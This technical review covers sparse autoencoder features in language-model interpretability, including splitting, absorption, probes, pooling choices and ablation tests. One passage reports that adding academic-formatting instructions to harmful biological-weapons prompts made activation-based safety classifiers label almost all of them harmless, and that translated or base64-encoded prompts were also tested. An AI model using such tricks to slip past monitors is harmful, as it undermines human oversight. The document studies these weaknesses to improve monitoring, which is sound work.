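A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct each activation vector from few active features. As a result, it can divide a broad concept among several narrower features, which is called feature splitting. A general feature can also fail to activate on some of its cases because a more specific feature covers them, which is called feature absorption. The SAE features grouped for a concept may therefore cover different cases of it, whereas correlated neurons can carry much the same signal.

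### How a concept splits

A small SAE might have one feature for mathematics. Its direction is a compromise between algebra and geometry, so it reconstructs neither exactly. A larger SAE can have a better-fitting feature for each, which makes the general feature unnecessary for both.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting using the first letter of a word, a concept with unambiguous labels. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by worked examples, and recorded the residual stream at the word itself. They then applied SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter.

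In one SAE on the model's first layer, two features matched the probe for L, one active on words starting with a lowercase l and the other on words starting with a capital L. To find such splits automatically, Chanin and colleagues trained probes on the best feature, the best two, and so on up to 15, and counted a split whenever one more feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Adding the second feature clearly raised the score for L but barely changed it for N. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs, which have fewer active features per token.

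A split like this does little harm if the researcher finds all the parts. Here that was easy, because both features clearly pointed in the probe's direction.

### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE on layer 3, one feature looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most of these words but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. A different feature, which responded to forms of "short", was active instead.

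This second feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S feature's (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature was on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature did, so the spelling information for "short" was in this feature. When Chanin and colleagues first removed its component along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

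The sparsity penalty explains why. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for the rest of what the model represents about "short". Suppose the two are perpendicular and have length 1. The SAE has to rebuild $g+s$, and it can do so exactly in two ways:

$$\underbrace{1\cdot g + 1\cdot s}_{\text{penalty } 2\lambda} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\sqrt2\cdot\frac{g+s}{\sqrt2}}_{\text{penalty } \sqrt2\,\lambda\,\approx\,1.41\lambda}.$$

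The second way uses one feature that combines both directions and leaves the general feature at zero. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training pushes the autoencoder toward this solution.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four perpendicular directions, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. They then made one rare direction appear only with the common one. The feature for the common direction stopped activating on those inputs, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing that direction. By the calculation above, this lowers the average penalty for the two features from $0.30\lambda$ to $0.27\lambda$.

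To measure absorption in language models, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly even though every feature for the letter was inactive. They counted a word as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and also pointed slightly in the probe's direction. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including SAEs for two other small models, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The method probably undercounts absorption, because it leaves out words for which the effect is split among several features or a feature for the letter is still weakly active.

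Looking at a feature's strongest activations cannot reveal this problem, because every example for the S feature could start with S even though the feature doesn't activate on "short".

### What newer SAEs change

Newer designs change the sparsity rule, the structure of the dictionary or the way each feature computes its activation. Top-K SAEs replace the sparsity penalty with a limit, keeping only the $K$ highest-scoring features active on each token. Absorption still occurs because combining two directions in one feature frees one of the $K$ places for another feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that in Top-K SAEs, the general feature usually had a positive score on the words where it failed to activate, but other features scored higher.

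Allowing more features to be active at once reduces the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, the chance that a general feature was active alongside a more specific one rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99 as the SAEs became less sparse. At the last stage, however, the features had become polysemantic again.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, train nested dictionaries of increasing size, and each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own. A general feature in the smallest dictionary is then less likely to miss cases of its concept, because the specific features that could cover those cases exist only in the larger dictionaries.

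Zhang and colleagues also question whether the general feature represents the letter. They repeated the first-letter task on 36 SAEs and chose, for each letter, the narrowest feature that was active on at least 70% of its words. Only 5% of these features closely matched the letter. The feature for b, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox".

In one SAE, the feature for tokens that start with s missed 682 of them, and 306 of those activated a feature for the fragment "st", which also responded to "estanding". Almost none of the absorbing features activated only on tokens that start with the general feature's letter, and about half of the tokens that activated them did not start with it. Absorption can therefore occur between two features that overlap, even when one concept is not a special case of the other.

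It is hard to repair a group by adding the absorbing features, because many of them respond to a single word or stem, sometimes with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Each of these accounted for about 1% of the general feature's misses, and together they accounted for 50% to 71%. Covering the gaps would take dozens of extra features, many of which would add false alarms.

### Repeated measurements and partial detectors

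Averaging works well when every member of a group responds to the whole concept and has its own errors, but badly when each member responds to only some cases of the concept.

Suppose a group has $n$ members with independent noise, and a member that responds to a text rises by $d$ standard deviations. If all members respond to every positive text, their mean has the separation of $d\sqrt n$ already given for uncorrelated units. If exactly one member responds to each positive text, the mean rises by only $d/n$ while its noise has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so its separation is

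$$\frac{d/n}{1/\sqrt n} = \frac{d}{\sqrt n}.$$

With nine members and $d=3$, the separation is 9 for repeated measurements and 1 for partial detectors. Averaging the partial detectors therefore gives an AUROC of 0.76, whereas taking their maximum gives about 0.92.

In another invented example, three features cover separate parts of a concept, which make up 40%, 30% and 20% of the positive texts. Each feature is also wrongly active on 2% of the negative texts.

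| Rule | Positive texts found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | 40% | 2% |
| Any of the three active | 90% | up to 6% |
| All three active | 0% | up to 2% |

The combined false-alarm rate ranges from 2%, if the three features fire wrongly on the same texts, to 6%, if they fire wrongly on different ones. Whether the extra coverage is worth the extra false alarms depends on how common the concept is. If it appears in 100 of 10,000 texts, the best single feature finds 40 of them and raises 198 false alarms. Flagging a text when any of the three fires finds 90, with up to 594 false alarms.

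Averaging can still rank texts correctly here, because SAE features are exactly zero when inactive. A positive text that fully activates one of the three features gets a mean of 0.33, which is higher than the zero for a negative text that activates none. But a negative text that activates all three at 0.4 gets a mean of 0.4 and ranks above the positive text.

The three features would also fail a check for whether the members of a group rise and fall together. If they are simply on or off, the correlation between the first two among positive texts is

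$$-\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.3}{0.6\times0.7}} \approx -0.53,$$

because a text that activates one never activates the other. A researcher who removed members that do not correlate with the rest would lose more than half of the positives. Such low correlations are to be expected after feature splitting. As Zhang and colleagues point out, split features that overlapped heavily would make too many features active at once, which the sparsity rule discourages.

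Low correlation isn't evidence of a good group either, because a feature that is active on a random 2% of texts is also nearly uncorrelated with the others. A better check is how many positives a new member finds that the rest of the group misses. The random feature would find about 2% of the tenth that the group misses, or 0.2% of all positives, while adding nearly 2 percentage points of false alarms. The feature that covers 20% of the positives adds about as many false alarms but finds a hundred times as many positives.

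### When features are too broad

Features can also respond to the whole concept and to many other things. Requiring several of these features to be active at once can remove the unwanted cases. Zhang and colleagues studied this rule, so their results on groups provide little evidence about averaging features or requiring only one to be active.

They treat a concept as the set of inputs that belong to it and ask whether a feature is active on exactly that set. A feature in a ReLU SAE, the type with a sparsity penalty, is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activation vectors. Let $C$ be the vectors that belong to the concept and $R$ the rest. $\mathrm{Conv}(C)$ is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains $C$, and a bar means that a set includes its edge. One suitable ReLU feature can separate the concept exactly if and only if

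$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(R)}=\varnothing.$$

Several features that must all be active can separate it under the weaker condition

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{R}=\varnothing.$$

A cluster of points surrounded by other clusters fails the first condition but can satisfy the second, because each feature can separate it from a different neighbour. In a two-dimensional test with such a cluster, the F1 score rose from 0.41 with one ReLU feature to 0.89 with seven. Suitable features can exist under these conditions, but training may not find them.

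For real data, Zhang and colleagues used ten classes of photographs and sentences from Yelp reviews rated one to five stars. They trained SAEs on the outputs of an image model and a text-embedding model, ranked the features by F1, and required the top $N$ to be active together, with $N$ up to 20. For photographs of a fish called the tench, five ReLU features raised the score from 0.45 to 0.77. For one-star reviews, three features raised it only from 0.54 to 0.59.

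Across all the ReLU SAEs trained in the study, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with more than one feature. This count somewhat favours groups, because the best group size seems to have been chosen using the test scores, and a single feature is only one of up to 20 sizes tried. With Top-K SAEs included, a single Top-K feature scored best overall for 12 of the 15 concepts.

These two results are compatible because a Top-K feature is active only if it outranks enough of the other features. Those features therefore help set the boundaries of its active region, which can even consist of several separate pieces. A single Top-K feature can do some of what a group of features does, but a researcher who looks at it alone will not see which other features shape its response.

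The effect of adding features also depended on sparsity. In very sparse SAEs, requiring more features to be active usually lowered the score, as expected if each feature covers a different part of the concept. In denser SAEs, the features were broader and often active together, and combining them usually helped. The same rule for combining features can therefore work for one SAE and fail for another trained on the same model.

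### Are SAE features more selective than neurons?

Splitting and absorption would matter less if SAE features were no better than the units they replace. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE features with "neurons" in Gemma 2 2B on five text-classification datasets. These "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream in the last layer. The residual stream's axes are arbitrary, so the comparison is a weak test of SAEs.

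For each class, the 50 units with the highest mean activation were listed. On AG News, which has four news topics, about 30% of the listed coordinates appeared in all four lists, compared with about 10% of the listed features from a 16,000-feature SAE. A 65,000-feature SAE had less overlap than the smaller one on every dataset.

They also measured how well each unit's activations separate the classes. If $f_c$ is the distribution of a unit's activations in class $c$, $M$ is the average of these distributions over the $k$ classes, and $H$ is entropy in bits, the score is

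$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M)-\frac1k\sum_c H(f_c)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically in every class and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. The table gives the average over all units.

| Dataset | Residual-stream coordinates | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| AG News | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Emotions | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
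| DBpedia (14 categories) | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The SAEs score higher throughout, but part of the gap may come from how the measure treats rare features. A unit whose activations all fall in one class gets a score of 1, so a feature active on only one review would count as perfectly selective. Fereidouni and colleagues exclude rarely active features from their later experiments but describe no such exclusion here.

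Those experiments suppressed one class and measured how much more accuracy the model lost on that class than on the others. Setting the relevant units to zero worked better with SAE features than with coordinates in only 11 of 40 comparisons. A second method reduced each activation according to how typical it was of the target class. If an activation of 3 is three times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the chance that it comes from a positive review is 75%, so this method reduces it to a quarter of its value. With this method, SAE features did better in 36 of 40 comparisons.

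The difference suggests that many SAE features respond to several classes but with different strengths, so setting them to zero damages the other classes too. The two methods also changed different sets of units, which may explain some of the difference. Both methods changed only the last layer, at the position of the model's answer, so they may have affected the answer word more than the concept behind it.

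### What happens as the group grows

If a concept is spread over many features, a longer list of features might capture more of it. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) tested how far this holds when removing a concept. They ranked an SAE's features with a probe for the concept, removed the top $N$, and measured the change in the raw scores (logits) for that concept and for others.

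They compared an ordinary SAE with a new design, both trained on the residual stream of Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba. An ordinary feature's score grows with the length of the activation vector as well as with its direction, although the model largely removes length before each block reads the vector. The new design computes

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x\rVert^{a}\cos(x,w_i) + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's direction and training sets $a$, $b$ and $b_i$. With $a=1$, length counts as much as in an ordinary SAE, and with $a=0$ only direction counts. Training settled on about 0.26 when all features shared one value of $a$, and on an average of 0.08 when each had its own.

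The table gives the effect on the target concept divided by the effect on other concepts.

| Features removed | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Cosine-scored SAE | 8.4 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 13.9 | 21.8 |

Removing 500 features had a similar effect on the target in both SAEs, at 0.44 and 0.37. The damage to other concepts was 0.30 in the ordinary SAE and 0.017 in the cosine-scored one. As the number of features removed rose from 2 to 500, the damage in the ordinary SAE grew about 107 times, while the intended effect grew only about 28 times.

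Naihin and Stambler attribute the damage to features that mainly respond to vector length. Of the roughly 64,000 features in the ordinary SAE that were ever active, about 56,000 had no counterpart in the cosine-scored SAE, and 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. Long lists include many such features, and removing them affects every concept. In the ordinary SAE, removing the first ten features caused no loss of precision, but removing 100 cut the ratio by more than half. These figures come from one training run of each SAE on one layer, so the size at which a list becomes too long may differ elsewhere.

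## Does a group score detect a concept better than simpler methods?

A group score usually doesn't detect a concept better than a well-built linear probe on the model's activations. Detectors built on SAE features have outperformed baselines in some comparisons, but often the baseline used only one token while the SAE detector used the whole text.

Most of the evidence concerns SAE probes, which are linear probes trained on the activations of SAE features. Training sets the weight of each feature, so an SAE probe normally detects a concept at least as well as a plain average of the same features, unless labelled texts are very scarce. If another method detects a concept better than SAE probes do, it probably also does better than plain averages.

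### What a fair test includes

Choosing the units on one set of texts and testing them on another guards against chance results, but not against flaws that both sets share. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found one SAE feature that classified the texts in three news datasets with an AUROC of about 0.99. They attribute this to the length of the texts, not their subject. The feature would score just as well on new texts from the same datasets, so a fair test also needs texts from another source, on other subjects or in another language.

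It also needs rivals, and each one answers a different question.

| Rival | What it means if the group score does no better |
|---|---|
| Best single unit | The other units add nothing |
| Random group, equally large and equally active | Choosing the units added nothing |
| Linear probe on all activations | The group has no advantage in detection, though it may be easier to read |
| A reader of the text alone | Detecting the concept does not require the model's activations |

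The random group has to match in activity because most SAE features are almost always silent. A detector that is simply on or off has

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{\text{share of positives flagged} - \text{share of negatives flagged}}{2}.$$

Randomly chosen features can be a weak baseline. Suppose a researcher draws ten features at random, and each is active on one text in 10,000 in either class. Together they are active on at most 0.1% of texts, so their AUROC cannot exceed 0.5005. A group of frequently active features could score higher just because the positive texts are longer. Randomly chosen neurons can be a strong baseline, as in the H-Neurons experiments.

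The reader of the text can be a classifier that counts words, or a language model that answers a question about the passage.

### Control tasks with random labels

A probe can also score well by learning the labels itself instead of finding information that the network has organised. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using probes that predict grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels have no grammatical meaning, so the probe can only succeed by memorising which label goes with each word. Much higher accuracy on the real task than on the control task is better evidence that the network has organised the information than high accuracy on the real task alone.

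Random labels used to test a group score have to attach to something that recurs across texts, such as a topic. If each text got its own random label, nothing about the labels would carry over to new texts, so the AUROC on held-out texts would be about 0.5 for any method. For a fraud detector, one could divide 40 topics at random into two halves, label one half positive, and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of units. If the resulting group detects this arbitrary set of topics in new texts with an AUROC of 0.90, then an AUROC of 0.92 for fraud is little evidence of anything specific to fraud.

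### How pooling over tokens changes the winner

An informal 2024 report from Anthropic, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, prompted much of the later work. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained linear classifiers on synthetic data to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. Some classifiers used SAE features and others used raw residual stream activations, both from the model's middle layer.

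The SAE probe outperformed the raw activations on every synthetic test set when it used each feature's maximum over the prompt. On the one test set labelled "human", using only the last token worked better than taking the maximum. Bricken and colleagues suspect that taking the maximum made the classifier overfit to synthetic prompts, because it produced about 100 times as many active features per prompt as using only the last token.

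They also tried taking the maximum of each raw coordinate over tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues object that this makes a weak rival, because the residual stream's axes are arbitrary. A better rival learns which tokens to read. If $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, their attention probe learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and computes

$$S = \sum_t \frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_r e^{q\cdot x_r}}\,(v\cdot x_t).$$

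The vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ determines what the probe looks for there.

Kantamneni and colleagues worked mainly with Google's Gemma 2 9B and 113 binary classification datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, they ranked sparse autoencoder (SAE) features by the absolute difference in mean activation between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a probe on them with an L1 penalty. To study pooling, they sampled 60 datasets and counted how often a 128-feature SAE probe outperformed the method it was compared with.

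| SAE probe reads | Raw-activation probe reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, whichever validates better | Last token or attention, whichever validates better | 8.7% |

These percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the changes depend on only a few datasets. On individual tasks, the SAE probe's advantage can disappear when an attention probe is included in the comparison. For example, on a hate-speech dataset, the best SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the last-token probe and 0.81 for the attention probe.

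The more favourable results for SAEs come from comparisons without such a competing method. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested GPT-4o on four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, judging whether the model's own factual answers were correct, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The SAE had about 512,000 features, and the probe used the maximum activations of the 1,000 features that differed most between the classes.

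This probe generally beat a probe on the raw activations at the last token, but it did worse on film reviews when there was little training data. An SAE probe that read only the last token did better there, so Tillman and Mossing attribute the worse result to the pooling, not the SAE. They suggest that the last token already holds most of the information about sentiment and that the other tokens mainly add noise. They did not try an attention probe, so part of the SAE probe's advantage on the other tasks may come from reading more tokens.

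*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* has a similar gap. The study summed each feature over all tokens, counted it as on if the sum exceeded 1, and trained a classifier on all the features. On toxic text in several languages, this classifier reached an F1 score of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on raw activations. But the raw probe read only the last token, which is a more likely explanation for the difference than the on-or-off rule. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same cut-off after taking the maximum over tokens, their SAE probes got worse.

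### Reading the text, or asking the model

A natural test of a group score's accuracy is to compare it with a method that uses only the text. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* compared SAE classifiers with TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones. The SAE classifiers often did better on tasks such as detecting harmful prompts. A group score that does no better than a text-only method may still be useful, because it needs only activations that the model computes anyway.

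Tillman and Mossing asked GPT-4o whether a passage contained, for example, violence, and used the difference between its raw scores for "Yes" and "No". This method needs no labelled examples and was competitive with probes on content moderation, though probes could beat it with enough training data. The clearest gap was in judging the model's own answers, where every kind of probe did much better than asking. An internal score can help here because someone who reads an answer to an obscure question often can't tell whether it is false.

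Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the question they gave the reader and did not let it reason before answering. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods. The harassment test had 149 positive and 373 negative passages, so an AUROC of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.02, and small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

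Tillman and Mossing combined the two approaches by adding the question after the passage and training a linear probe on the raw activations at the last token, where the model is about to answer. This prompted probe did best with few labelled examples and roughly matched the SAE probe with many. Applying an SAE to the prompted activations helped little more. They suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token, and that taking the maximum of SAE features over tokens has a similar effect because it collects that information directly.

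### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

SAE probes might do better when the training data are poor. If a few features already represent the concept, the probe has fewer weights to learn and is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the training labels.

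For the first two tests, they measured how much a careful user would gain by adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (the standard linear probe), nearest neighbours and small neural networks. On each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data, first choosing from the five methods alone and then with SAE probes included. Picking the method on test data would have favoured the set with more options.

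Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any training size or class balance. With ample, balanced data, the selection procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. At the smallest training sizes, most methods had perfect validation scores and ties went to the SAE probe by rule, so the procedure mostly chose SAE probes, but performance still did not improve. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

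Flipping labels makes the validation data unreliable as well, so for that test they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage on average.

One result looks better for SAEs. In a dataset of sentences labeled by people as grammatical or ungrammatical, the output of a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels, and many of those labels looked wrong. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature was more accurate than a probe with 128 features, which was more accurate than logistic regression.

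This comparison favors the single feature, because a classifier that disagrees with the original labels for any reason scores well on those sentences. The three detectors were about equally accurate on the full set of sentences with corrected labels. Kantamneni and colleagues also found the labelling errors using logistic regression, by looking at the sentences where it most confidently disagreed with the label.

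### New languages and formats

A detector built from concepts instead of surface patterns should keep working when the wording changes. Bricken and colleagues found some support for this when they translated harmful and harmless prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and encoded some in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. On these prompts, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the probe on raw activations had 0.90, a larger gap than on the original prompts. Biology text made up 90% of the extra training mix for this SAE, so its features may have been unusually detailed on that subject.

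Later comparisons mostly favored simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes trained on eight datasets, using 300 altered examples for each. They changed the language in some tests and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others. The performance of SAE probes often dropped more than that of logistic regression. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. The feature was much more active on the English phrase than on its translations, and not active at all on the French one.

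Tillman and Mossing trained detectors on English passages and tested them on other languages. SAE probes generalised worse than last-token probes that did equally well in English. When they trained on single messages and tested on conversations, the methods differed less.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, detectors of toxic text trained in English scored 15% to 20% lower on other languages than detectors trained in those languages. The paper contradicts itself on whether a small group of features would transfer better. It describes groups of 10 to 50 features as consistently worse than the full set, but also as having a higher average F1. Training on examples in each expected language is safer than relying on features to work across languages.

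### One feature, a few, or hundreds

In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, using more features usually improved detection. SAEs with more active features per token also did better, while dictionary size hardly mattered. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The number of features needed depends on the concept. Tillman and Mossing found that about 1,000 was roughly optimal, but with plenty of training data, ten were competitive for detecting harassment.

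A single feature can be a poor detector even of the concept in its own label. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tested ten concepts, each defined by the label of one SAE feature in a version of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE detector scored each text by that feature's maximum activation. It was compared with two other detectors. The first was a direction in the residual stream. A language model wrote 25 sentences as closely matched examples with and without the concept, and the difference in average activations between the two groups gave the direction. The second was an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Some of the negative texts were "hard", meaning they were on a related topic but avoided the concept.

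| Detector | AUROC, all negatives | AUROC, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means direction | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| Single labelled SAE feature | 0.704 | 0.693 |

The feature should have had an advantage, since its own label defined the task. Its low score suggests that the label describes the feature poorly or that the feature covers only some of the cases, as happens with absorption. But Balasubramanian and Feizi did not look for other features of the same concept, so this result doesn't show how well a group would do. The figures for hard negatives also come from only about five such texts per concept.

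In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested what a small group of features adds. They used photographs of birds that people had labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and photographs of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models and counted a group as active if any of its features was active.

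The procedure builds each group one feature at a time, starting with the feature that best matches the annotations. It then sets aside the positive images that this feature covers and adds the feature that best matches the remaining ones, repeating until another feature no longer raises the group's F1 score.

A hypothetical example shows why this beats taking the top features from a ranking. Suppose ten images show a striped belly. Feature A is active on six of them and on one image without a striped belly. Feature B is active on four of those six and no other images. Feature C is active on three of the four that A misses and on a different image without a striped belly.

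| Feature or group | Striped bellies found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 0.71 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0.57 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.43 |
| A or B | 6 | 1 | 0.71 |
| A or C | 9 | 2 | 0.86 |

Ranked individually, A and B come first, but B adds nothing to A. The stepwise procedure picks A and then C.

Groups of at most three features scored higher than the best single feature for every type of SAE tested. On the bird attributes, they still scored well below a linear probe on the image model's output. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per group, the groups for half of the bird attributes contained five or fewer.

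They also ran the same procedure on an untrained SAE with random weights. Its scores rose with dictionary size, because with more features, one is more likely to match by chance. They therefore subtracted the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's. Comparisons of text detectors could include the same control.

A group can match the annotations for an attribute by responding to something that usually appears with it. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird while leaving the rest of the picture alone. After filtering out bad edits, they had 2,933 pairs of images. They measured how much more often a group became active when its attribute appeared than when it disappeared. Larger Top-K SAE dictionaries matched the annotations better, but the groups' response to the edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. Some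 of the improvement in matching on ordinary photographs therefore probably came from other properties of the birds or the background.

### Are named parts worth some accuracy?

A user might accept a less accurate detector if they can see what it responds to. Bricken and colleagues trained decision trees, which classify an input with a short series of yes-or-no questions. One simplified tree used only three features, which represented dangerous pathogens, spreading something through the air, and keeping a pathogen alive. The trees performed worse than the linear classifiers, but a person can quickly check a tree that small.

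Named features also revealed a misleading correlation in the synthetic data. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, which happened to be more common in harmless prompts. Bricken and colleagues added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts in three wordings. Both the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe then classified almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Phrases found by inspecting the raw coordinates with the largest weights, mostly expressions of thanks, caused far fewer misclassifications.

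Kantamneni and colleagues reply that an ordinary probe can reveal similar faults if someone inspects it differently. In a dataset of human and machine-written text, an SAE feature that responded to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, because machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop. They ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it was also most active on punctuation. They grant that SAE features have a practical advantage because many are already labelled. They also grant that an SAE can show several separate reasons, while a probe gives one overall direction.

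The two methods can also work together, with the raw probe making the decision and the features helping a person investigate it. Bricken and colleagues instead supplemented the SAE features with a classifier trained on the part of the activations that the SAE failed to rebuild. Where the SAE features alone had done worse than the raw activations, the combination did as well, although the added classifier doesn't use named features.

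Labels help only if they are accurate, and a feature labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" detected places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to use labels to improve a detector. They had a language model rank eight features for the "living room" task by how relevant their labels sounded, and kept only the top ones. This raised the AUROC on the French sentences by 0.024, a small part of the drop caused by translation. The lowest-ranked feature, whose label described laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight on those sentences, at 0.65.

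## Does changing the group change what the model does?

A score can detect a concept well even if the model never uses the units it combines. To find out whether the units matter, researchers change them while the model runs and look at the output.

Let $B$ measure a behaviour, such as the share of answers that contain bad advice. Ablation sets the group's activations $a_G$ to a typical value $\bar a_G$, or to zero. Steering adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $v_G$ to the residual stream $h$. The effects are

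$$E_{\text{ablate}} = B(\text{unchanged}) - B(a_G \leftarrow \bar a_G), \qquad E_{\text{steer}}(\alpha) = B(h+\alpha v_G) - B(h).$$

The researcher decides when the units change, so the topic or length of the text cannot explain the result. But disturbing almost any part of a model can alter its output, so the effects need to be compared with those of equally large changes to other units. The suppression tests on H-Neurons did not settle that comparison.

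A clear effect on the model's behavior doesn't show that the score measures the concept. Suppose amplifying a feature for the word "sorry" makes a model refuse requests, because refusals usually begin with an apology. The feature can cause refusals, but other units may normally cause them. A refusal score based on this feature would also be high on any letter of apology.

### Backups and unusual activations

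Ablation can miss a group's role if other units can produce the same effect. If a model writes French whenever unit A or unit B is active, and both usually are, removing only one of them usually won't stop the model from writing French.

A well-studied task for GPT-2 small is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads normally supply the name, and eight others are known backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads outside the main three by the effect of removing each one alone. This ranking separated the backups from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.60. Ranking the heads by how much their effect grew once the main three were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94.

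*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes the Hydra effect, a similar compensation between whole layers in Chinchilla 7B. Some of this compensation comes from the step that rescales the residual stream before it enters a block. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a group is unimportant, especially if the group leaves out close copies of its members.

Steering can fail in the opposite way, by producing the behaviour through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, which can be harmless but can also activate such a pathway.

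*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested whether researchers can spot such cases by planting extra pathways in models. The distance between changed and natural activations was a poor guide. On one task, its AUROC for identifying interventions that worked through the planted pathway was 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. Looking for unusual activity in individual units later in the network gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway produced such activity.

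In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in later units. But in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one method's successes on subject–verb agreement seemed to rely on such activity.

Changing a whole group makes unusual combinations more likely. If all units in a group vary equally, raising each by one standard deviation moves the group's mean by $\sqrt{k_{\mathrm{eff}}}$ of its own standard deviations, where $k_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective number of independent units. For 1,000 units, that is 3.1 standard deviations if their noise correlation is 0.1, and 31.6 if they are independent. The group's mean therefore leaves its normal range even though each unit stays within its own. Activating all the features that came from splitting is a more extreme case, because ordinary text may never activate them together.

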